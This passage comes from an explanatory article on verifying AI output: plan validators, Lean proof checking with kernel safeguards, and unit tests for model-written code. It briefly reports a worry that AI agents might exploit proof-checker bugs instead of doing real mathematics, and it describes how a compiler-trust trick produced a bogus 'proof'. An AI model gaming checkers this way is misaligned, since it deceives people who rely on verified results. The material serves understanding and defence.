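2. Unit tests run the goal test on known cases. It should accept [24] and reject [24, 1], because the second list still has an unused number.
3. A search runs on a few sample problems and looks for illegal moves. In this game, every action must leave exactly one number fewer.
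4. Further tests look for missing moves. From [6, 4], for instance, the function should be able to reach [24], [2] and [−2].

When a test fails, the model receives the failed case and an instruction to work out the cause before rewriting the function. People still have to supply the tests, but they don't need to read the code.

Cao and colleagues tried five models on five domains, with five trials each. With the illegal-move test, the best trial solved every problem in nearly all combinations of model and domain. GPT-4o averaged between two and six calls per domain, where two is the minimum. The problems were small enough for a simple search, so the results concern the correctness of the code more than the difficulty of planning.

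Code could pass the tests and still be wrong. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones around a grid, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked for walls but not for other stones. Without the illegal-move test, the code passed every other unit test but solved none of the evaluation problems, because its plans pushed stones into occupied squares. A one-line test that no two objects share a square would have caught this. The researchers checked every final solution separately, using VAL in Blocksworld and Sokoban.

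### Models that plan alone

By 2025 some models could plan well without critics. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were much harder than the usual tests for language models, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and VAL checked the models' plans.

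The 2026 version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. Scorpion Maidu was the best classical planner overall. The tasks in the last column use random strings in place of all names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
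| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none with scrambled names.

Gemini led in total, but the results varied widely by domain. It did best where plans repeat a similar pattern, as in Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches. In Rovers, the planner solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini.

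Scrambled names do not entirely rule out memory, because a model may recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure. Gemini's reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen further in the domains it did not recognise, but it fell by seven tasks in each group.

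These results overturn the claim that language models cannot produce executable plans by themselves, and the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that the choice of model makes little difference. Their best evidence for approximate retrieval was that performance collapsed when the names in a problem were changed, but this collapse has almost disappeared in the strongest model.

The critics also argued that a model that spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. But a model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens before it answers. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that when Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. The older claims could still hold for models that answer without such reasoning, and GPT-4.1's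 scores are consistent with that. The critics had already moved in this direction by October 2024, when Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever.

There is still good reason to check plans with an outside tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to discard invalid plans. Classical planners also still need less computing power. They ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

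### What a loop adds to a strong model

A loop can help only with problems that the model gets wrong, so its value depends on the model. La Malfa and colleagues compared models with and without a loop on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with loop | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with loop |
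|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-5.4's average rose from 28% to 98%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 98%. In this system the model translates the problem into PDDL, an outside planner finds the plan, and the validator's error messages guide repairs to the translation. Checking alone did not produce GPT-5.4's gain, because the planner also did the searching that GPT-5.4 had to do by itself in the other condition.

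GPT-5.4's scores without the loop are also surprisingly low. The much older o1-preview solved 94% of PlanBench's Logistics problems and 53% of its Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.4's settings, the prompts or the marking may explain part of the difference. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its scores for the same set of answers varied by up to 12 points between runs, though this is far less than the gains in the table.

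The experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues isolate the checker's effect better, because o1-preview wrote the plans both with and without it. On 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24% alone and 98% within seven rounds of feedback. On Sokoban, its success rate rose from 13% to 44% with feedback.

A loop that translates the problem into PDDL can also make a good model perform worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, La Malfa and colleagues' system lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%. A likely reason is that the models made mistakes when writing PDDL for puzzles they could have solved directly.

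### Valid plans and shortest plans

The planning tasks above accept any valid plan. If the task is to find the *shortest* plan, VAL can no longer check the whole answer. A four-block example from Bohnet and colleagues' prompt shows why. Block A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. This plan has six actions:

1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put down A.
3. Unstack B from C.
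4. Stack B on D.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

Now suppose the hand first puts B on the table, then picks it up again and stacks it on D. This plan has eight actions, and VAL accepts it too. VAL can confirm that each plan works, and anyone can count the actions, but neither check rules out a five-action plan.

In this case, a short argument shows that any plan needs at least six actions. B and C have to move because the goal puts them on different supports, and A has to move because it is on top of B. Each block takes one action to lift and one to place. This argument relies on the structure of the problem rather than on the plan, and harder problems may have no argument this short. If the user asks instead for a plan of at most six actions, the simple check works again.

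Bohnet and colleagues avoided the difficulty by building Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. They also ran a planner that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, but it solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit.

When each tower contained one block that the goal required, Gemini 3 Pro produced valid plans for about 58% of tasks and shortest plans for 21%. With two such blocks in each tower, the share of valid plans stayed at about 58%, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision". If VAL's validity check were the only filter on the two-block tasks, about 17% of the accepted plans would be shortest plans, and resampling until a plan passed could not raise that share.

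The same gap can go unnoticed in a working system. Natural Plan's meeting task asks for a schedule that meets as many friends as possible. After the format check, Gundawar and colleagues used only one critic, which tested whether each meeting was feasible. A feasible schedule that included only one friend out of ten would pass. Their claim that every output is guaranteed correct therefore holds for feasibility but not for the user's stated goal.

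A search can guarantee that a plan is as short as possible by ruling out every shorter one. Breadth-first search, which AutoToS used for Blocksworld and Sokoban, examines all states one action away from the start, then all states two actions away, and so on. The first plan it finds is a shortest one if the successor function is correct and lists every legal move. If the function omits a move, the search may return a longer plan, and VAL will still accept it.

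Proving that no plan exists presents the same difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but invalid plan for 54. VAL would reject all of those plans, but a repair loop would keep prompting the model for new ones until it reached its limit, because it could not distinguish an impossible problem from one that the model had failed to solve.

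Language models also seem to find questions about all possible plans harder to learn. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible or whether a given plan reached the goal. They helped little with questions about whether any plan could reach a given state, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

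## Formal proofs checked by computer

VAL cannot confirm that no shorter plan exists, because that is a claim about every possible plan. Many theorems are claims of this kind. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. No list of examples could establish this, but a proof can, and a computer can check the proof if someone writes out every step. A program that does this checking is called a *proof assistant*. Ramos and colleagues used one called Isabelle on the Jacobian counterexample. Much of the recent AI work uses another, Lean, and its main library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, which human experts review.

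### What Lean checks

A Lean proof is code that a person or a model usually writes as a series of *tactics*, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "rewrite the goal using this equation". Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and earlier results. Soundness depends only on the kernel, so a faulty tactic or a poor choice of tactic can at worst produce a proof that Lean rejects.

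A short example is the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by cases on the second number: m + 0 is m, and m + (k + 1) is (m + k) + 1. That makes n + 0 = n immediate, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. A first attempt might be:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [ih]
```

The line marked `zero` handles n = 0, where both sides come out as 0 and the tactic `rfl` confirms that they match. The line marked `succ` assumes the claim for some number k and has to prove it for k + 1. The assumption, 0 + k = k, has the name `ih`, and `rw [ih]` is an instruction to replace 0 + k with k. Lean stops there with an error: it cannot find the pattern 0 + k in the goal 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The idea is right, but the brackets are in the wrong place. The repair is to regroup the sum first, using the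 associative law from Lean's library:

```
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The goal becomes (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 and then k + 1 = k + 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The error message gave the pattern Lean could not find and the current goal, just as VAL reports a failed action and its unmet precondition. A model in a repair loop with Lean receives similar messages.

### From olympiad problems to the classification of simple groups

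Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, used Lean to train the generator as well as to check its answers. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and was trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Bad translations did little harm at this stage, since a proof of the wrong statement is still a correct proof. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, but took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

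By May 2026, a simple repair loop was enough to solve some open research problems. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) describes a newer system that solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent that alternated between a language model and Lean's error messages reproduced all nine solutions.

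Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem meant translating an existing proof, which Andrew Wiles had published in 1995. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and the only mathematical guidance from a person was an occasional remark about what to do next. The run began on August 7, 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

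In their first attempts, the agents failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after switching to a shared graph of theorem statements that showed which results depended on which. An agent could pick one statement and prove it while others worked elsewhere. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so the project consisted of tens of thousands of small repair loops, which could build on each other's results. This approach needs a reliable checker, because if each of the 29,500 theorems independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion.

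In October the company Axiom Math did the same for a much longer proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them all: some infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians had proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents under human direction produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books for the project.

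The translation exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Axiom then proved the theorem with a different argument.

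### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so ordinary refereeing was impossible.

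The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people behind Lean and its library certified the proof as correct. They had worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
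2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not another?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The code represents the negative even integers as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input.

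Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. But code can compile and still prove something other than the advertised theorem. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

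The kernel needed more attention than a year earlier because AI models had become good at finding bugs in it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in these discoveries in 2026, and a worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

Bugs outside the kernel can also produce bogus proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this in Lean. For a one-character slice at an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program gave the whole text. Together, these results "prove" that an empty string is not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick worked only because the proof instructed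 Lean to trust its compiler. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom that exposed the trick. Sutherland ran the same check on the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The main defence against bugs in the kernel itself is to run several kernels written by different authors in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. One of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that this guarantee depends on set theory being consistent and on Lean's official kernel, which checked the formal proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also make it give a wrong result, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust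 and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure.

Con-leche checked the exported Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, an independent kernel, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A third kernel, lean4lean, failed to check five modules when it reached its limit on computing steps, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Failures to check a proof cause some delay but do not threaten soundness.

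### Statements that do not mean what was intended

Any proof-checking kernel can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

Buzzard's example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample. People trying to prove the statement would notice the mistake, because they couldn't prove it. The mistake would do more damage if the statement were used as an assumption, because "if this version of Fermat's Last Theorem holds, then X" has a trivial proof for any X.

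A bad definition can have the same effect. If someone defines a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, it is easy to prove that 1 is prime. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents six deliberately misleading Lean files. All six compile, and five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, while the sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime. Printing the axioms exposes two of them, and rechecking with a kernel exposes another. The other three pass every automatic check, including an independent kernel, because they alter definitions or types and leave the logic intact. A person can catch these only by reading the statement and looking up the definitions.

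Formal code may also prove a real result other than the one in the paper's title. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard, writing on Xena, counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but readers could easily assume it did.

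Reading the definitions can be a large job. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but stating the classification of simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he thought the existence of the proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real simple group, because if they did, the claim that the list is complete would be false and nobody could prove it. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list only makes completeness easier to prove.

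### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the material to a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that there was a Lean proof and a 1,147-page written one.

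The committee did not need to follow every step of the Lean proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." In early November they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written argument.

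They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Existence theorems are prone to this problem, because if the formal statement lists too few of the properties an object must have, something other than the intended object may satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the construction was better than the original formal theorem had shown. But it took people who knew the physics to see what the theorem was missing.

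The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction relies, a fault that no proof checker detects. Human review was taking longer than the computer check, and on November 25 the committee released the remaining material from OpenAI with each item marked as unassessed.

### Finding and translating proofs

A kernel that checks the Riemann proof in minutes is little help in finding that proof. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with expert knowledge, according to coverage that Torres summarises. AlphaProof Nexus had an equally reliable checker but solved only nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Lean's error messages concern individual steps. They can show that brackets are in the wrong place, but not that induction was the wrong approach or that the proof needs an idea from another field.

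A one-line theorem may need millions of lines of proof, whereas a graph colouring is never much longer than the description of its graph. Complexity theory guarantees quick checking only for proofs of limited length. If the length is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. When a repair loop runs out of attempts, the statement may be unprovable or the model may have missed the proof, as with impossible Blocksworld goals. AlphaProof's attempts at disproof help only when a disproof exists and the system can find it.

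Even a known proof takes a lot of work to translate into Lean. People leave out obvious steps and cite earlier papers, but a Lean proof must include every step and can rely only on results that someone has already formalised. The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Lines of Lean per page of the human proof give a rough idea of it.

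| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Pages of written proof | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 | About 100,000 |
| Classification of simple groups | 43.1 million | About 15,000 | About 2,900 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Over 250,000 | Under 70 |

The figure for Fermat is so high because Wiles's 129 pages build on a large body of mathematics that Mathlib did not contain, and the agents had to formalise that too. The 15,000 pages on simple groups include much more of the groundwork they depend on. The written versions for the Riemann hypothesis seem to have been nearly as detailed as the code.

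The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens. Formalising a proof can be much quicker when more of the groundwork already exists or the argument is shorter. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity.

A larger finished proof is also harder to check. When Anthropic sent Buzzard the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People are already proposing Lean libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura warns that the current way of running independent kernels will not scale that far.

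According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a rushed one would "do lasting damage". One obvious danger is a wrong definition that nobody has read. Later theorems would build on it, and the kernel would accept their proofs.

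## Programs checked by unit tests

A proof in Lean covers every case of a theorem. Programmers can prove programs correct in a similar way, but this takes a lot of work, and most rely on *unit tests* instead. A unit test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing the tests is good evidence that the program works, but it establishes this only for the tested inputs.

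HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, includes a task to return the positive numbers in a list. This function does it wrongly:

```
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(x) for x in l if int(x) > 0]
```

A program meant to return the positive numbers in a list might first convert each number with `int`. Given [−1, 2, −4, 5], it correctly returns [2, 5]. Given [0.5, 2.5], it returns [2] instead of both numbers, because `int` drops the fractional part. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a model-written program with this kind of fault that passed HumanEval's own tests because they used only whole numbers. Another program passed although it could not handle an empty list, and a third contained a loop that was too slow for large inputs.

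Some of these cases are debatable, because the task descriptions are often unclear about how to handle unusual inputs. On one task, some programs raised an error when given an empty list, but the tests required them to return an empty list.

### How often wrong programs pass

Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as a false acceptance if it passed the checker but failed a stricter set of tests. The checker was the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. The stricter tests came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. The study used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

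The longer suites are also finite, so the true number of false acceptances may be higher. They also contained errors. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the longer ones, whichever model had written it. The researchers traced most of these failures to a bug in how MBPP+ compared large numbers, and dropped those tasks.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try. Such a model cannot match that accuracy by resampling, even with unlimited tries, because its remaining wrong programs pass the same tests as its correct ones.

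Tasks with poor tests caused much of the problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

### A formula for success with an imperfect checker

The coverage formula assumes that the system can recognise a correct candidate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that allows for both kinds of checking error. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, t the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. Each try can end in three ways:

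- The tests accept a correct program, with probability a = tp.
- They accept a wrong program, with probability f(1 − p).
- They reject the program, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance of any acceptance.

Resampling stops at the first acceptance. For it to return a correct program on try k, the tests must reject the first k − 1 programs and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding this up for k = 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

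(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the tests accept at least one program within N tries, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The product therefore approaches a/s, which is the precision ceiling.

Suppose the tests accept every correct program (t = 1) and one wrong program in ten (f = 0.1). If the model is right on 20% of tries, then a = 0.2, the share of programs that pass is s = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the ceiling is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. On a harder task, where the model is right on 2% of tries, s = 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.118 and the ceiling falls to about 0.17.

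| Tries | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 87% | 17% |

With 100 tries at the harder task, the model would very probably write a correct program, but the loop usually stops before then at a wrong program that passes the tests. The same tests are therefore much less useful on hard tasks, where people most want extra tries to help. To reach a ceiling of 90% at p = 0.02, the tests could accept no more than about one in every 440 wrong programs.

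If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any t, and false rejections only mean more tries. A small f also does little harm when there are few tries. Iyengar proves that over N tries, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, which is one percentage point for ten tries at f = 0.001.

Like the coverage formula, this formula applies to a single task, and f varies widely between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on each problem's public tests and then on its full test set. For most problems, no wrong program passed the public tests, but for some problems many did.

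### Why weaker models do worse

Stroebl and colleagues speculated that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. Iyengar's analysis of their data suggests a simpler explanation: weaker models write many more wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them. Iyengar measured f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval. This share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o.

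Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and use those two values of f. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, the tests accept the 100 correct ones and about 14 of the 900 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 from the strong model, the tests accept the 850 correct ones and about 47 of the 150 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. Iyengar describes the rise in f as a replication of the earlier result, but the two papers divide by different totals, and their trends are opposite.

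If someone upgrades the model but keeps the same tests, f may rise well above the estimate made from the older model's programs. A strong model's mistakes probably tend to be in unusual cases, which short test suites often omit.

### When to stop trying

Users may prefer no program to a wrong one, especially if the error could create a security hole. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss, which they varied from 0 to 8. They did not deduct anything for computation. With a loss of 4, the best limit on tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison (two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Code Llama).

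Programs accepted on later tries are more likely to be wrong, even though each try is independent of the last, because some tasks are harder for the model than others. The model usually passes the tests on easy tasks within a try or two, so a task that is still unsolved after several rejections is probably hard, and a larger share of the programs accepted on hard tasks is wrong.

The researchers' theoretical model, with settings taken from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, shows how quickly this can happen. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model writes a correct program with probability 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These are the chances on each try if the tests have rejected all earlier tries.

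| Try | Tests accept a correct program | Tests accept a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third try does more harm than good on average, so the best limit is two tries. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the best limit is one. If it does ten times as much, it is better not to try at all.

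In the experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten. For Code Llama and Command, however, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with the number of tries, and the best number was much higher when the penalty for a wrong program was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Checking the work of software agents

A software agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a whole codebase. Iyengar studied a 32-billion-parameter agent on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from public code repositories. The agent answers an issue with a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Another language model checked the patches by estimating the probability that each was correct. Iyengar used unit tests only to determine which patches actually resolved their issues.

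With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of issues. This fell to 25.1% when the system submitted only patches with an estimated probability of being correct of at least 0.5. The checker had rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. Under Iyengar's scoring, a filter can never help with a single attempt, because submitting nothing and submitting a wrong patch both count as failures. The filter might still be worth using if wrong patches did more harm than missing ones.

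The best threshold depended on the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method estimated the error rates from a small labelled sample. It used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Submitting the patch with the highest estimate did better still, beating the best fixed threshold by 4.4 percentage points with 16 attempts.

If no agent can resolve an issue, more attempts or a better checker won't help. Of the 500 issues in the full benchmark, 26 had not been resolved by any of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined.

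### Repairing a program or starting again

When a program fails a unit test, a system can show the model the failure and ask it to repair the program instead of writing a new one. Many early studies compared repair with a single attempt, so their results combined the effect of the feedback with the effect of extra attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with writing the same number of programs from scratch. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, and found that repair gave modest gains in some settings and none in others.

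On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition questions, GPT-4 did best when it spent its budget on many first drafts and few repairs of each. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. More drafts make it more likely that at least one is close enough to correct to be worth repairing.

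The quality of the diagnosis mattered more. Programmers explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then attempted repairs using either their explanations or its own. Its repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. Olausson and colleagues found that 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the humans' 80.

Two later experiments reached partly different conclusions. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the problems with repair and 79.9% with five fresh samples. Repair did better than fresh samples for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% versus 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% versus 86.0%). Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% with either method.

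These differences are only a few problems each. The sampling settings also differed, with repair using the model's most likely output each time and resampling using a fairly random setting.

Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens than resampling for all four models. That comparison probably favours repair, because the repair loop stopped once a program passed, while the resampling total seems to include all five samples for every problem. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

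*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) removed both differences. All retries used the same random setting, and every method stopped once a program passed. The experiment also included a placebo, in which the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, but no details. The models were small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of 378 MBPP+ tasks solved within eight retries.

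| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
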